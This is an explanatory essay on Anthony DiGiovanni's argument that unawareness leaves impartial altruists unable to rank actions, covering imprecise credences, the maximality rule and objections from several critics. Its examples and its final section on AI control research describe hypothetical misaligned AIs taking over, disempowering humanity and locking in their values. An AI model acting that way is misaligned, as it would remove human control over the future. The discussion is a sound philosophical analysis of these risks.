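# Anthony DiGiovanni on unawareness and the limits of impartial altruism as a guide to action

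## What the sequence claims and how unawareness differs from uncertainty

*The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* is a sequence of four essays by Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale. He published it in June 2025 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money), and on LessWrong, a related forum on rationality and AI. The essays concern impartial altruism, the aim of making the total consequences better, counting everyone affected, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni argues that this aim alone does not justify preferring any action, including doing nothing, to any other.

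DiGiovanni bases this on unawareness, meaning that many possible consequences of any action have not occurred to us, or have occurred to us only in rough outline. He thinks this makes the actions incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. He does not suppose that these consequences are mostly bad, and he does not think they balance out.

The claim applies to ordinary charity as well as projects to shape the distant future, because a malaria programme also has effects that last for centuries. It also applies to people who are not consequentialists if they choose a career or a cause for its effect on the world as a whole. It does not affect other moral reasons, such as compassion, the care people owe to those they love, and rules against dishonesty. One reader of the first essay asked whether killing one's family and friends would be worse for total welfare than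 giving to a shrimp welfare charity. DiGiovanni answered that one obviously should not do it, because of other moral norms, but that nothing is obvious about welfare across the cosmos.

DiGiovanni sets up the problem in the first essay and argues in the second that intuition cannot replace an accounting of large-scale consequences. The third, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), contains his formal model. In the fourth, he examines strategies that effective altruists usually regard as robust, such as doing research or saving resources for later, and judges each of them inadequate. He recommends reading two background posts first. In "Winning isn't enough", Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni reply to people who would skip the theory and do whatever seems to work. They argue that knowing a strategy works requires at least a rough view of how it leads to better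 consequences, including unseen ones. "Should you go with your best guess?" is about whether a rational person must reduce uncertainty to exact probabilities.

### Expected value when every outcome is known

The usual tool for choosing under uncertainty is expected value (EV), the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Write w for a possible world, meaning one complete way the cosmos could go, v(w) for how good that world is, and p(w | A) for the probability of that world if one does A. Then:

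EV(A) = Σ p(w | A) × v(w)

DiGiovanni gives a case with two worlds. In world X, action B saves two more lives than action A. In world Y, A saves one more life than B, and Y is three times as likely as X. If nothing else can happen, X has probability 1/4 and Y has 3/4, so A's expected lead over B is (3/4 × 1) − (1/4 × 2), or a quarter of a life. Someone who does this sum may not know which world will come about, but she knows she is weighing a 1/4 chance that B saves two more lives against a 3/4 chance that A saves one more.

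In DiGiovanni's view, this knowledge is what makes expected value a sensible guide. He puts little weight on the better-known defence, which appeals to theorems showing that anyone who avoids certain self-defeating patterns of choice acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. Those theorems do not imply that one should take an impartial value function, attach numbers to vague descriptions of the future and maximise the result.

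### What unawareness takes away

People think in hypotheses rather than complete possible worlds. Each hypothesis is a coarse description that covers a great many worlds. One example is "misaligned AI takes over", where misaligned AI means AI with goals its makers did not intend. The worlds this hypothesis covers differ enormously in value, since some of these systems might be far more spiteful than others. If the hypothesis replaces world X in the sum above, the "two lives" drops out, because the function v assigns numbers only to individual worlds. She could use an average over the worlds the hypothesis covers, but she has never listed them. Any figure she writes down therefore comes from some further model or hunch, and she needs a separate argument for it.

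Other worlds fall under no hypothesis that anyone has thought of, and together they make up the catch-all. One can add "everything I haven't thought of" to the sum as another line. That description contains next to no information about whether A or B does better there, so the trade-off between this line and the others is undefined as well. (L. A. Paul and John Quiggin had earlier called the two conditions coarse and restricted awareness.)

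The catch-all remains a problem even when the future is divided into "misaligned AI takes over" and "misaligned AI does not take over", which together cover every possibility. To put a value on either half, people imagine concrete versions of it, such as an AI that fills the reachable universe with paperclips, and their list of versions is again incomplete.

A reader raised a better objection, that a die can come to rest in more exact positions than anyone could list, yet everyone still gives a six the probability 1/6. DiGiovanni replied that a gambler cares only about the number of pips on top, so the variation she cannot describe makes no difference to her. An impartial altruist, however, cares about the welfare of every being in all of space and time, which a coarse description leaves out. For the same reason, he thinks unawareness is only a small problem for someone choosing a present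 for an old friend or treating a headache.

DiGiovanni illustrates the damage unawareness can do elsewhere with an example about artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Someone who wants to protect humanity from extinction, but has never heard of the alignment problem (the difficulty of giving such a system the goals its makers intend), might well favour building superintelligence faster so that it can help against every other danger. The reasoning is sound given the hypotheses the person knows about. The missing hypothesis reverses the conclusion, and before learning of it the person had nothing in their calculation that could have served as a warning.

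### Earlier arguments about cluelessness

Philosophers had worried for decades that nobody can tell which of two actions has the better total consequences, a condition they call cluelessness. In 2016, Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguished two forms of this worry. Suppose I stop to help an old lady across the road. I delay her, myself and many strangers by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children some of those strangers conceive, and everything those children go on to do follows from my choice. These effects don't fade with time. They don't cancel out either, because when many independent effects each push the total up or down, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. So I can never be much more than 50% confident that helping has the better actual consequences.

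Greaves thinks this simple cluelessness is harmless, because expected value survives it. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century there is a mirror story, just as plausible, in which not helping does. I should give the two equal probability, and their contributions to the comparison cancel exactly. (A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, disputes her distinction and concludes that the trouble is worse than she believes.)

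Complex cluelessness is different. It arises, on Greaves's definition, when three conditions hold:

1. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other.
2. We have some reasons to think the reverse.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so they don't simply cancel out.

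Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, took this further by comparing the same charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a young child's life with bednets at about $4,500. Very small changes in the probability of human extinction could outweigh the direct benefits of either gift, and nobody knows whether a donation raises or lowers that probability. Using imprecise credences and a permissive decision rule, which the next section explains, Mogensen concluded that an impartial donor need not prefer either charity to the other, although most effective altruists would think the choice easy. He acknowledged that he could not prove that a rational person's probabilities must be spread widely enough for this result, and he rested that step largely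 on intuition.

Neither paper treats unawareness as a problem in its own right. Joe Roussos did so briefly in "Unawareness for Longtermists", a talk at an Oxford workshop in June 2021. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are especially important, and Roussos argued that they are probably unaware of the most significant of those effects.

DiGiovanni develops this observation into a full argument. He regards unawareness as a major source of complex cluelessness but distinguishes the two, since a person could be fully aware of the possibilities and still be unable to give them exact probabilities. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, makes the same distinction. Unawareness also provides a reason, which Mogensen lacked, why the probabilities should be so spread out. And it extends beyond "crucial considerations", the effective altruist term for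 single insights that would overturn a plan. Someone who had discovered all of those could still fail to foresee the particular chains of cause and effect that follow from an action.

### Is it just more uncertainty?

Before the sequence appeared, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, had considered conscious unawareness and judged it no special threat. They point out that everyone uses coarse models. Leaving out an important detail can change an expected value and therefore a decision, but so can lacking any other information, and they call the two failures "precisely analogous". They judge a decision by whether it was rational given the information the person had. They grant that longtermists in the Middle Ages might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of speeding up science. They propose giving the catch-all a probability and a value like any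 other outcome. If someone later spells out part of it, some expected values will change, but the earlier decisions will still have been rational when people made them.

DiGiovanni denies that unawareness is analogous to uncertainty. A person who is only uncertain can state precisely the outcomes she is trading off, but does not know which will occur. She cannot do this under unawareness, and because impartial values apply to fine-grained outcomes, there is no precise expected value for her to be uncertain about. Roussos had already pointed out that advocates of the catch-all do not explain how to value it.

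I think this reply shows that the analogy isn't exact, but it proves less than it may appear to. An insurer never lists all the ways a house can burn down, yet it prices "house fire" well because it knows the average loss from its records. Coarse categories do no harm when something outside them determines what number to assign. So the dispute is about whether anything determines the number for "misaligned AI takes over" or for the catch-all, as those records do for house fires. DiGiovanni accepts that his opening essay only raises the problem, and he argues in the later ones that any particular number would be arbitrary.

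### The argument in its 2026 form

A year later, DiGiovanni (2026) restated the case in *Cluelessness* as three premises and a conclusion, so that critics could say which part they reject. The EA Forum held an essay competition on the argument that summer. The new version does not depend on any particular formal model. Its central concept is the c-preference, a preference for one action over another based on an impartial altruistic comparison of their possible consequences.

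1. The normative premise: a c-preference for A over B needs an "expectation" that our idealised self would assign A the higher EV. It is not enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb; we need grounds for thinking that a full accounting would favour it.
2. The conceptual premise: if our understanding of A and B is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting that self to rank A above B, below B or level with it, and the two are incomparable. Someone who sees too little should suspend judgement instead of forcing a guess.
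3. The empirical premise: our understanding of any pair of actions is in fact that coarse. No choice we face is simple enough, seen from the standpoint of the whole cosmos, to escape.
4. The conclusion: we are not justified in c-preferring any action to any other. Concern for the total good does not tell us what to do.

The idealised self has our evidence but can reason far better than we can. It can consider a practically complete set of hypotheses in full detail and add up the results, which we cannot. DiGiovanni himself puts "expectation" in quotation marks, and he concedes that it is unclear what it means to have expectations about such a being's calculations. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the forum in July 2026, he agreed that some other way of aggregating all the consequences could replace expected value as the standard, though anyone who relies on one would have to show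 that the idealised self would favour A on that basis.

The conceptual premise rules out both exact expected values and the looser habit of always settling on a best guess. DiGiovanni uses "coarse enough" to mean that the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing detail. He says he feels relatively confused about the normative premise and the case against best guesses, and he expects criticism of these to be the most useful.

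The empirical premise rests partly on past cases in which people found that a project they thought beneficial might do harm. DiGiovanni's clearest example in *AMA* is the campaign to get people to eat less beef. Many who cared about animals thought it plainly good until they considered that diners might switch to chicken or fish, which means far more animals per meal. Another participant, who had read about that effect years earlier, was unconvinced. This participant saw it as a known risk that people had perhaps misjudged, and said effective altruists seemed to have gained a good deal of evidence since 2016 but few new hypotheses. DiGiovanni answered that people in such cases often knew of the danger only in outline and gave it too little weight because they had not seen the specific way it could arise. That may be right, but if every underestimated risk counts as coarse awareness, it becomes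 hard to tell unawareness from ordinary misjudgement, and his reply to Greaves and MacAskill depends on that difference.

DiGiovanni thinks that with much more evidence and better models of the cosmos, people might come to have justified c-preferences between some actions, though the bar seems very high to him. When asked in *AMA* whether humanity is becoming less clueless, he guessed that it is, slightly, mainly because people living through rapid progress in AI are better placed to reason about what will govern the far future.

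## How imprecise credences make actions incomparable

DiGiovanni wants to suspend judgement between actions without giving up probability altogether, so he uses imprecise credences. These represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, called a representor, instead of a single distribution. In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), he imagines someone trying to work out whether a pause in AI development would make a global catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might hand the lead to less careful developers. After much thought, she can't say whether the pause is more likely to help or to harm, and the two don't seem equally likely either. DiGiovanni writes her credence that it would help as the interval from 0.45 to 0.65. He means that her evidence supports nothing narrower, not that the interval contains a correct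 figure that more thought would reveal.

Some imprecision is hard to deny. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at "0.50496847". Most people would find this silly, and Clifton concludes that the only remaining question is how imprecise a belief should be in a given case. A defender of exact probabilities could reply that the last six digits never affect anyone's decision to take an umbrella, and DiGiovanni's argument needs imprecision wide enough to affect decisions.

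### From hypotheses to a set of expected values

DiGiovanni constructs unawareness-inclusive expected value (UEV) in four steps:

1. List the hypotheses one is aware of, such as "misaligned superintelligence takes over", and add the catch-all.
2. Split each into finer scenarios. These stand in for complete possible worlds.
3. Give every scenario w a value v(w). Then, for a strategy s, collect the probability distributions over the scenarios that one's evidence and principles allow. Call this set P.
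4. Work out one expected value for each distribution in P.

The UEV of the strategy is the set of results:

UEV(s) = { Σ p(w | s) × v(w), for each p in P }

In DiGiovanni's toy case, "misaligned superintelligence takes over" has only two versions. The AI either fills the reachable universe with paperclips or leaves humans 1% of it. One distribution gives these versions weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. DiGiovanni doesn't assign values to the versions, so this example uses 0 for the paperclip future and 10 for the other, purely as an illustration. If a strategy is certain to end in such a takeover, its expected value is (0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 10) = 2 under the first distribution and 8 under the second, so its UEV is {2, 8}.

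These inputs are arbitrary too, since "humans keep 1%" still covers countless worlds. DiGiovanni admits this, and also that nothing fixes the ends of an interval at exactly 0.45 and 0.65, but he calls the model the least bad way of formalising a vague state of mind. He says any formal model of vague beliefs has to draw boundaries somewhere, but a single number adds a further choice that the evidence does not support. This answer is fair when two actions are incomparable by a wide margin, but less convincing when the verdict depends on whether one borderline distribution belongs in the set.

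To compare strategies, DiGiovanni adopts the maximality rule, under which one strategy is better than another if and only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the representor. Three made-up actions show how this works:

| Action | EV under the first distribution | EV under the second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 2 |

B is better than A even though their ranges overlap, because its value is higher by 1 under each distribution. C has the same range as B, but its value is 5 higher than A's under the first distribution and 3 lower under the second, so A and C are incomparable.

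To reach his conclusion, DiGiovanni therefore has to show that, for every pair of actions, the difference in expected value is positive under some distributions and negative under others. Deep uncertainty about the future is not enough to show this, because someone might have no idea whether the future will be wonderful or dreadful and still know that B improves it a little.

He blames the catch-all for much of this. Suppose that someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that may have experiences) learns that public sympathy for AIs could help misaligned ones take over. Perhaps she should become more pessimistic about the possibilities she still hasn't thought of, but to work out how much, she would need to know how likely she was to come across this hypothesis given each of the things the catch-all might contain. People come across hypotheses through their interests,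 their reading and their friends. An urge to act might lead them to think of the hopeful ones first, and a dislike of risk the gloomy ones. Robi Rahman, a commenter on the EA Forum, replied that if new discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we should correct the estimates and carry on. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries suggest corrections in several directions, and that the overall correction is ambiguous.

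She cannot solve this problem by sorting the known possibilities more carefully. She might classify futures by how hard it is to detect sentience, how much the public sympathises with AIs and how cooperative the AIs are. But each added feature multiplies the number of categories, and ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024. Within each category, she would still have to weigh how much cruelty her campaign prevents against how much it weakens human control over AI.

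### Why incomparable options are not tied

If two options are exactly equal, any small improvement to one makes it the better choice. A small improvement to one of two incomparable options can still leave neither better. For example, the strategy with a UEV of {2, 8} is incomparable with one that is certain to produce 5, because the certain strategy is better under the first distribution and worse under the second. That remains true if the certain value rises to 5.5.

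DiGiovanni's example is an open letter calling for an AI pause, which nearly 34,000 people had signed. Suppose the number rises to 40,000. This is some evidence for a pause, and every distribution in the representor should shift slightly in its favour. But he thinks someone who had no idea whether a pause would help should still have no idea. Michael Dickens, who entered the essay competition on the argument, doesn't share this intuition. He says he would have learned something from the extra signatures, and that when he wavers over such a question, his credence is changing as he thinks. DiGiovanni replied that he had used the example to explain what imprecision implies, not to argue for it.

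Even if researchers settle all the tractable questions about a pause, its overall effect remains indeterminate as long as the answers to the intractable ones could reverse it.

Incomparability also affects the search for "robustly positive" projects, meaning those that are better than doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 under both distributions, a cautious project is worth 1 under both, and a bold project is worth −5 under the first and 5 under the second. The cautious project is robustly positive and the bold one isn't, but they are incomparable, so an impartial altruist has no reason to prefer the cautious one. Now suppose starting the cautious project would make a colleague abandon the bold one. The cautious project's advantage over doing nothing becomes 6 under the first distribution and −4 under the second, so it is no longer robustly positive.

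### Objections to imprecise credences

DiGiovanni objects to resolving this incomparability by averaging the distributions and maximising expected value. With equal weights, {2, 8} would become 5, but he argues that equal weighting gives different answers depending on how one frames the problem. Suppose a plan needs two independent steps to succeed, each with a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The plan's chance of success then lies between 0.04 and 0.64, with a midpoint of 0.34. Taking the midpoint for each step first gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Equal weights are justified for the two sides of a fair coin because the sides are symmetrical, but he sees no such symmetry between different ways of weighing evidence about the far future.

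Gregory Lewis, a forecaster who has written against imprecise credences, would weight the distributions unequally. He points out that people usually have some sense of which distributions are more plausible, and that under maximality a single distribution that disagrees is enough to make two actions incomparable, even when all the others favor the same one. DiGiovanni regards this sense as one more piece of evidence, which people can take into account without knowing exactly how much it should count. That is a good reason to doubt any particular average, but it doesn't explain why a distribution that someone finds barely credible should be enough to make actions incomparable, just like one she finds natural.

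Lewis also worries that someone with a wide representor cannot learn from evidence. If my credence that a coin of unknown bias will land heads covers everything between 0 and 1, no number of tosses will narrow it, because some distributions in the set will always barely change in response. DiGiovanni would start with a narrower set. He thinks principles such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, rule out the extremes, although these principles are themselves vague.

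Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that precision is unavoidable in practice. He says that even waiting for more information is a choice, and that when we act, "we still have to cash out our uncertainty". DiGiovanni answers that a person can choose A without believing that A has the better total consequences. If maximality permits both options, she can decide on other moral grounds, such as a duty to help end an ongoing atrocity. This reply succeeds, because having to choose does not give her an impartial reason to pick one option over the other.

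Another objection is that people with incomplete preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose a woman owns the strategy that is certain to produce 5. Someone offers to swap it for the one with a UEV of {2, 8}. She finds the two incomparable, so she may accept. She is then offered a certain 4.9 in exchange for her new strategy. These are also incomparable, so she may accept again. She has gone from 5 to 4.9, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Johan Gustafsson has used such cases to argue that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.

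Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, reaches a similar conclusion about credences. In the paper's example, a person is offered a bet that loses $10 if some hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false, then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. A person whose credence in the hypothesis runs from 0.2 to 0.8 may refuse each bet and forgo the sure $5. A person with any exact credence would find at least one of the bets worth taking.

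DiGiovanni points out that nothing compels her to refuse both bets. If she knows what is coming, she can see that taking both beats refusing both under every distribution, and plan accordingly. She can avoid the money pump in the same way. DiGiovanni adds that the money-pump argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options still open, not on what one gave up earlier. He finds this principle far less plausible than his own normative premise. I think this defence works, but it means the woman must turn down 4.9 because she once owned 5, while someone else facing the same options could accept it. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also notes that a decision procedure can be safe from money pumps and still be a bad one.

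DiGiovanni rejects the suggestion that we should bet on the chance that we are not clueless. On this view, if there is a 10% chance that we can trust our judgement that a project is good, and nothing can be said in the other 90% of cases, we should act on the 10%. DiGiovanni replies that a small advantage would break a tie, but it need not make incomparable options comparable. Suppose the project is worth 1 if we can trust our judgement, and otherwise is worth −5 under one distribution and 5 under another. Its overall expected value is (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × −5) = −4.4 under the first distribution and 4.6 under the second, so its sign is still indeterminate.

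DiGiovanni takes more seriously a different wager, in which someone gives some weight to the theory that rational people have exact credences and acts on it because so much is at stake if it is true. He doubts that anyone can compare the stakes under that theory with the reasons that count under his own. He also finds it odd to wager on arbitrary numbers for the sake of impartial altruism, which is appealing because it rejects arbitrariness. He isn't very confident in this last reply, and the wager remains open to anyone who seriously doubts that credences should be imprecise.

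Lewis's main objection is that, in practice, people like us make better decisions when we commit to exact numbers. DiGiovanni asks what "better" means here. If it means higher expected value according to an exact distribution, the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. In *The Learning Trap*, dan.pandori (2026) simulated agents who act on best guesses and agents who respect incomparability. Such a test can show which agents do well on the chosen problems, but someone still has to argue that these problems resemble the choices altruists face. Lewis's objection is not circular when people get feedback, as they do when they bet on elections and can count their winnings, but nobody can get such feedback on total welfare across the cosmos.

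Greenblatt argues that maximising a precise expected value can be the right ideal even if people cannot live up to it, though he leaves open how far they should follow it explicitly in practice. DiGiovanni replies that a standard for us has to fit our evidence and abilities. He also doubts that an unlimited reasoner would have exact credences, because it would need prior probabilities, and it isn't clear that any principle singles out one set. Yet his normative premise refers to what an idealised version of ourselves would conclude. If that idealised version did have a precise expected value, it would be natural to try to estimate it, and DiGiovanni would have to show that every estimate is arbitrary.

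### Everyday choices and cosmic ones

DiGiovanni argues that ignorance of this kind doesn't prevent us from comparing everyday actions, such as eating a sandwich or skipping it. Some hypothesis that has never occurred to us might imply that the sandwich will kill us. But we understand how food affects the body well enough that a hidden lethal mechanism would be arbitrary to posit, and people have a long record of success with problems on this scale. Our credences about the sandwich are still slightly imprecise, but every reasonable distribution assigns a high probability to its being safe.

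He thinks both reasons fail for an impartial altruist. Nobody has observed a civilisation after superintelligence, or contact between such a civilisation and aliens, and people get almost no feedback on their theories about either. The record is also discouraging. Like the campaign against beef, the first warnings about dangerous AI seemed plainly useful, but they may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it. Altruists have also kept finding larger populations to care about, first farmed animals, then wild ones, then everyone in the far future.

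In many of these cases, nobody knows whether the earlier verdict was wrong. For example, we can't say whether the early warnings about AI did more harm than good. The record is a reason to distrust confident verdicts about the total good, but it doesn't establish how imprecise people's credences should be.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that people with limited minds never have a complete model of anything, even in fairly simple decisions. He asks why this should make them clueless about the impartial good if it doesn't make them clueless in ordinary life. Dickens similarly argues that because unawareness concerns what lies outside our models, nobody can know that we are less unaware about eating a sandwich than about the far future. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. He thinks how we fill in the missing details can reverse a comparison of total consequences,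 but not the decision to eat lunch. This is enough to answer the charge that the argument would paralyse us in daily life. People have eaten an enormous number of sandwiches, and we would have noticed if many of them were deadly for unknown reasons.

### How far can a best guess be trusted?

Forecasters regularly make successful predictions without a complete list of possibilities. In December 2017, after hardly looking into the question, Lewis estimated a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. No country did, and he got a Brier score of 0.02. The score measures squared error, so 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always said 50% would get 0.5. Lewis averaged about 0.23 across his forecasts, and the median forecaster scored about 0.32 on the same questions. Superforecasters, who have the best records in this kind of prediction,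 can do much better than chance. Lewis infers that similar guesses about which actions are best should at least be better than nothing.

DiGiovanni accepts that superforecasters have an impressive record, but he questions how far it carries over from geopolitical events, which depend on familiar kinds of human behaviour. The evidence may support a couple of decimal places of precision, while a decision about AI risk can depend on much smaller differences in probability. An expected value also combines many estimates, and modest imprecision in each can make the total very imprecise. Superforecasters' probabilities on AI risk questions differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate.

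Dickens thinks this reasoning would also undermine ordinary forecasting, since one could equally say that success up to 2025 is no evidence about 2027. He places dice, geopolitics and the far future on a single spectrum of predictability and sees no good place to draw a line. DiGiovanni can agree about the spectrum, because he does not claim a difference in kind. But Lewis and Dickens need the far future to be predictable enough to outweigh the ways in which intuition might mislead us there, and a record in geopolitics cannot establish that.

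Dickens also argues that people can have good reasons they can't state. For example, mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. But proofs eventually show which mathematicians have good instincts, and altruists get no such check on their guesses about the cosmos.

Dickens's last defence is that unknown considerations cancel out in expectation. He imagines that Alice has two hidden piles of objects and asks him which is heavier. He can think of weak reasons on each side, and he would expect them to balance. If she then showed him a pebble from the left pile, he would lean towards that pile, because she is more likely to have drawn from the bigger one. A commenter objected that the pebble is strong enough evidence to override the earlier reasons, so the example doesn't test whether they cancelled. A better test would be a breeze that blows a little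 dust from one pile to the other. But this example doesn't settle the matter, because Dickens could consistently bet on the pile that gained dust and DiGiovanni could consistently refuse to bet.

Richard Chappell, in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), makes a more careful case for best guesses. He grants that he has no procedure for picking an exact credence, but says that one exact credence could still be the most warranted. Philosophers also lack a procedure that reliably produces true answers, and they still hold beliefs. He is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be worse in prospect than he is in DiGiovanni's premises taken together.

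A commenter asked Chappell to imagine an "Anti-Richard", who knows everything Chappell knows but judges that a nuclear war would be good overall, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful. The commenter asked why we should trust one of them over the other. Chappell answered that one could ask the same about someone who expects the future to be unlike the past, and that in the end we have to look at the claims and judge. The commenter replied that we do have a reason to trust people who say that jumping off a cliff is deadly, since evolution has weeded out those who thought otherwise. Nothing similar has tested anyone's judgement about the total consequences of a nuclear war. Chappell's comparison with general scepticism does not remove this difference. But the difference means only that the judgement lacks one kind of support, and Chappell denies that a belief needs such support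 to be reasonable.

DiGiovanni's position also depends on judgement. People do not have sets of probability distributions in their heads, so nobody can measure how imprecise their beliefs about the cosmos ought to be. He acknowledges that we might be making up these degrees of imprecision, but replies that a critic would have to show that such rough judgements are arbitrary. Lewis and Chappell could ask him to show that their best guesses are arbitrary. His task is easier in one respect, since he only has to argue that the reasons do not favour either action, while they have to say which one the reasons favour. But if someone considers everything DiGiovanni lists and still finds that the reasons slightly favour one action, his model does not show that they have made a mistake.

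## What the argument implies for work on AI safety

DiGiovanni applies his model to AI control, research on using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He asks whether an impartial altruist should prefer this work to living an ordinary life. He chose AI control only as an illustration, and he expects other projects to face the same problems.

### Four possible futures

The model concerns lock-in, an event after which the long-run course of civilisation is hard to change. DiGiovanni distinguishes four outcomes:

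- Rogue: AIs that have disempowered humanity lock in their values and colonise space.
- Benevolent: relatively benevolent humans do this instead.
- Malevolent: relatively malevolent humans do it.
- Other: everything else, including futures in which civilisation on Earth is destroyed.

Work on AI control changes how likely each outcome is, but not how good it would be. Its net effect is the sum of each change in probability times the value of that outcome:

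Net effect = Σ Δp(outcome) × v(outcome)

The four probabilities always add up to 1, so the four changes add up to 0. DiGiovanni gives a range for each number. For example, the work might make a rogue future up to 2 percentage points less likely or up to 1 point more likely. A benevolent future might be worth anything from 0.2 to 2, on a scale that puts a rogue future between 0 and 1. One combination within his ranges favours the work:

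| Outcome | Change in probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 |

If a benevolent future is worth only 0.2 and nothing else changes, its contribution falls to +0.0020 and the total becomes −0.0122.

The total is positive only if a benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue one. The work can therefore do harm in this model even if benevolent humans would certainly make better use of the universe than rogue AIs, because only half of the probability taken from the rogue future goes to the benevolent one. The rest goes to outcomes worth nothing or less.

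### Two ways to be wrong

A project has outcome robustness if moving its target in the intended direction would be good overall. DiGiovanni doubts that preventing a rogue AI takeover has this property. Humans might think less carefully than AIs before permanently fixing their values, or cooperate less with other civilisations, and some human motives are frightening. The drop from 2.0 to 0.2 represents doubts of this kind.

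Work is implementation robust if it moves the target as intended, without side effects large enough to outweigh the benefit. Work on AI control might make companies complacent about misalignment, speed up AI development, or attract people who would otherwise have done more useful safety work. It might also intensify a race between countries that ends in a war with new weapons of mass destruction.

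DiGiovanni illustrates these failures with two more comparisons. In the first, the total falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045 when the work makes a rogue future half a percentage point more likely instead of half a point less likely. A rogue future is worth 0 here, so the loss comes entirely from "other", which is worth 0.5 and loses an extra percentage point of probability. In the second, the work makes a rogue future 0.2 percentage points less likely in both cases. The total is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, but −0.0003 if four-fifths of it goes to "other", which is worse than a rogue future in this comparison.

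DiGiovanni says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air", and that this is the point, because nothing justifies narrower ranges. The example therefore shows what follows if such ranges are reasonable, but not that they are. He also lets the values vary independently, which makes it easier to find combinations with opposite signs. Some reasons to place a high value on a future controlled by rogue AIs would also apply to one controlled by humans, such as the view that almost any advanced civilisation would create a lot of value. Someone who accepts this might rule out combining 0.7 for rogue AIs with 0.2 for benevolent humans. But some negative results would remain, since the total of −0.0003 comes from setting benevolent humans at 0.6 and rogue AIs at 0.1.

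Greaves and MacAskill reject ranges this wide. They think no reasonable representor contains a distribution under which work on AI risk saves only one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly underestimate the potential for such work to backfire. The two sides disagree about whether a reasonable person could expect AI risk work to do net harm, and a more careful estimate of its benefits would not settle that.

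His case for wide ranges rests on the two problems described earlier, that people discover hypotheses in a biased way and that categories stay coarse however finely one divides them. He adds that in AI safety, a few early thinkers and their communities influenced which ideas everyone else came across. Researchers are also still separating the meanings of "alignment", and "alignment succeeds" would need its own catch-all. These are good reasons to distrust a narrow range, but they don't establish any particular range. Someone who knew in detail how AI companies use control research might be able to rule out that it makes a takeover more likely.

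### Extending what we know to what we don't

Many effective altruists would say that unknown effects cancel out. MacAskill, for example, thinks the chance that an action does harm through unpredictable ripple effects is offset by the chance that it does more good than expected. DiGiovanni answers that the two chances can't stay balanced once someone discovers a new hypothesis. For the effects to still cancel out after the campaigner for digital minds discovers one, her reasons to become more pessimistic about what else she has missed would have to exactly match her reasons to become more optimistic.

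DiGiovanni told Robi Rahman, who wanted to correct the estimates and carry on, that the overall correction is ambiguous. This refutes the assumption that unknown effects cancel exactly. Someone could still start by assuming that they balance and make a rough correction after each discovery, unless every such correction is arbitrary. DiGiovanni and the defenders of best guesses disagree about whether that is so.

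Even if most of the considerations we know favour AI control, DiGiovanni doesn't think we can infer that most of the unknown ones do too. That inference would be like using a poll of a thousand voters to estimate how the rest will vote, which works only if the sample is representative. He thinks our sample of hypotheses isn't representative, and we can't assume its bias is zero just because we don't know its direction.

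Past successes might be a better guide. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagines an effective altruist in 1800 who couldn't have foreseen the next two centuries but might have guessed correctly that peace, wisdom and philosophical reflection were worth promoting. Perhaps they are still worth promoting, but DiGiovanni thinks this record is weak evidence about outcomes on a cosmic scale, because human welfare over those two centuries depended on familiar social and economic forces. Farmed animals are an awkward case for Tomasik, because a stable and prosperous civilisation also built factory farms. Whether the guess was correct also depends on the person's goal. Someone in 1800 who wanted above all to save immortal souls would regard modern philosophy as a disaster.

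Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has defended simple arguments on the grounds that an argument with many steps can fail at any of them, so the effects it predicts are less likely than those that follow in one step. DiGiovanni accepts this about any single effect, but there may be an enormous number of complicated ones. If a one-step effect has a probability of 0.5 and a thousand equally large complicated effects have a probability of 0.01 each, the complicated effects together have twenty times as much weight. They could still cancel out, but then the defence of simple arguments again depends on assuming that they do.

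### Aiming at events that are close

DiGiovanni considers a focus on near-term lock-in one of the strongest approaches in theory. If AI could settle the long-run future within a decade or so, an altruist could have a lasting effect by influencing an event she may live to see, without having to predict the next thousand years.

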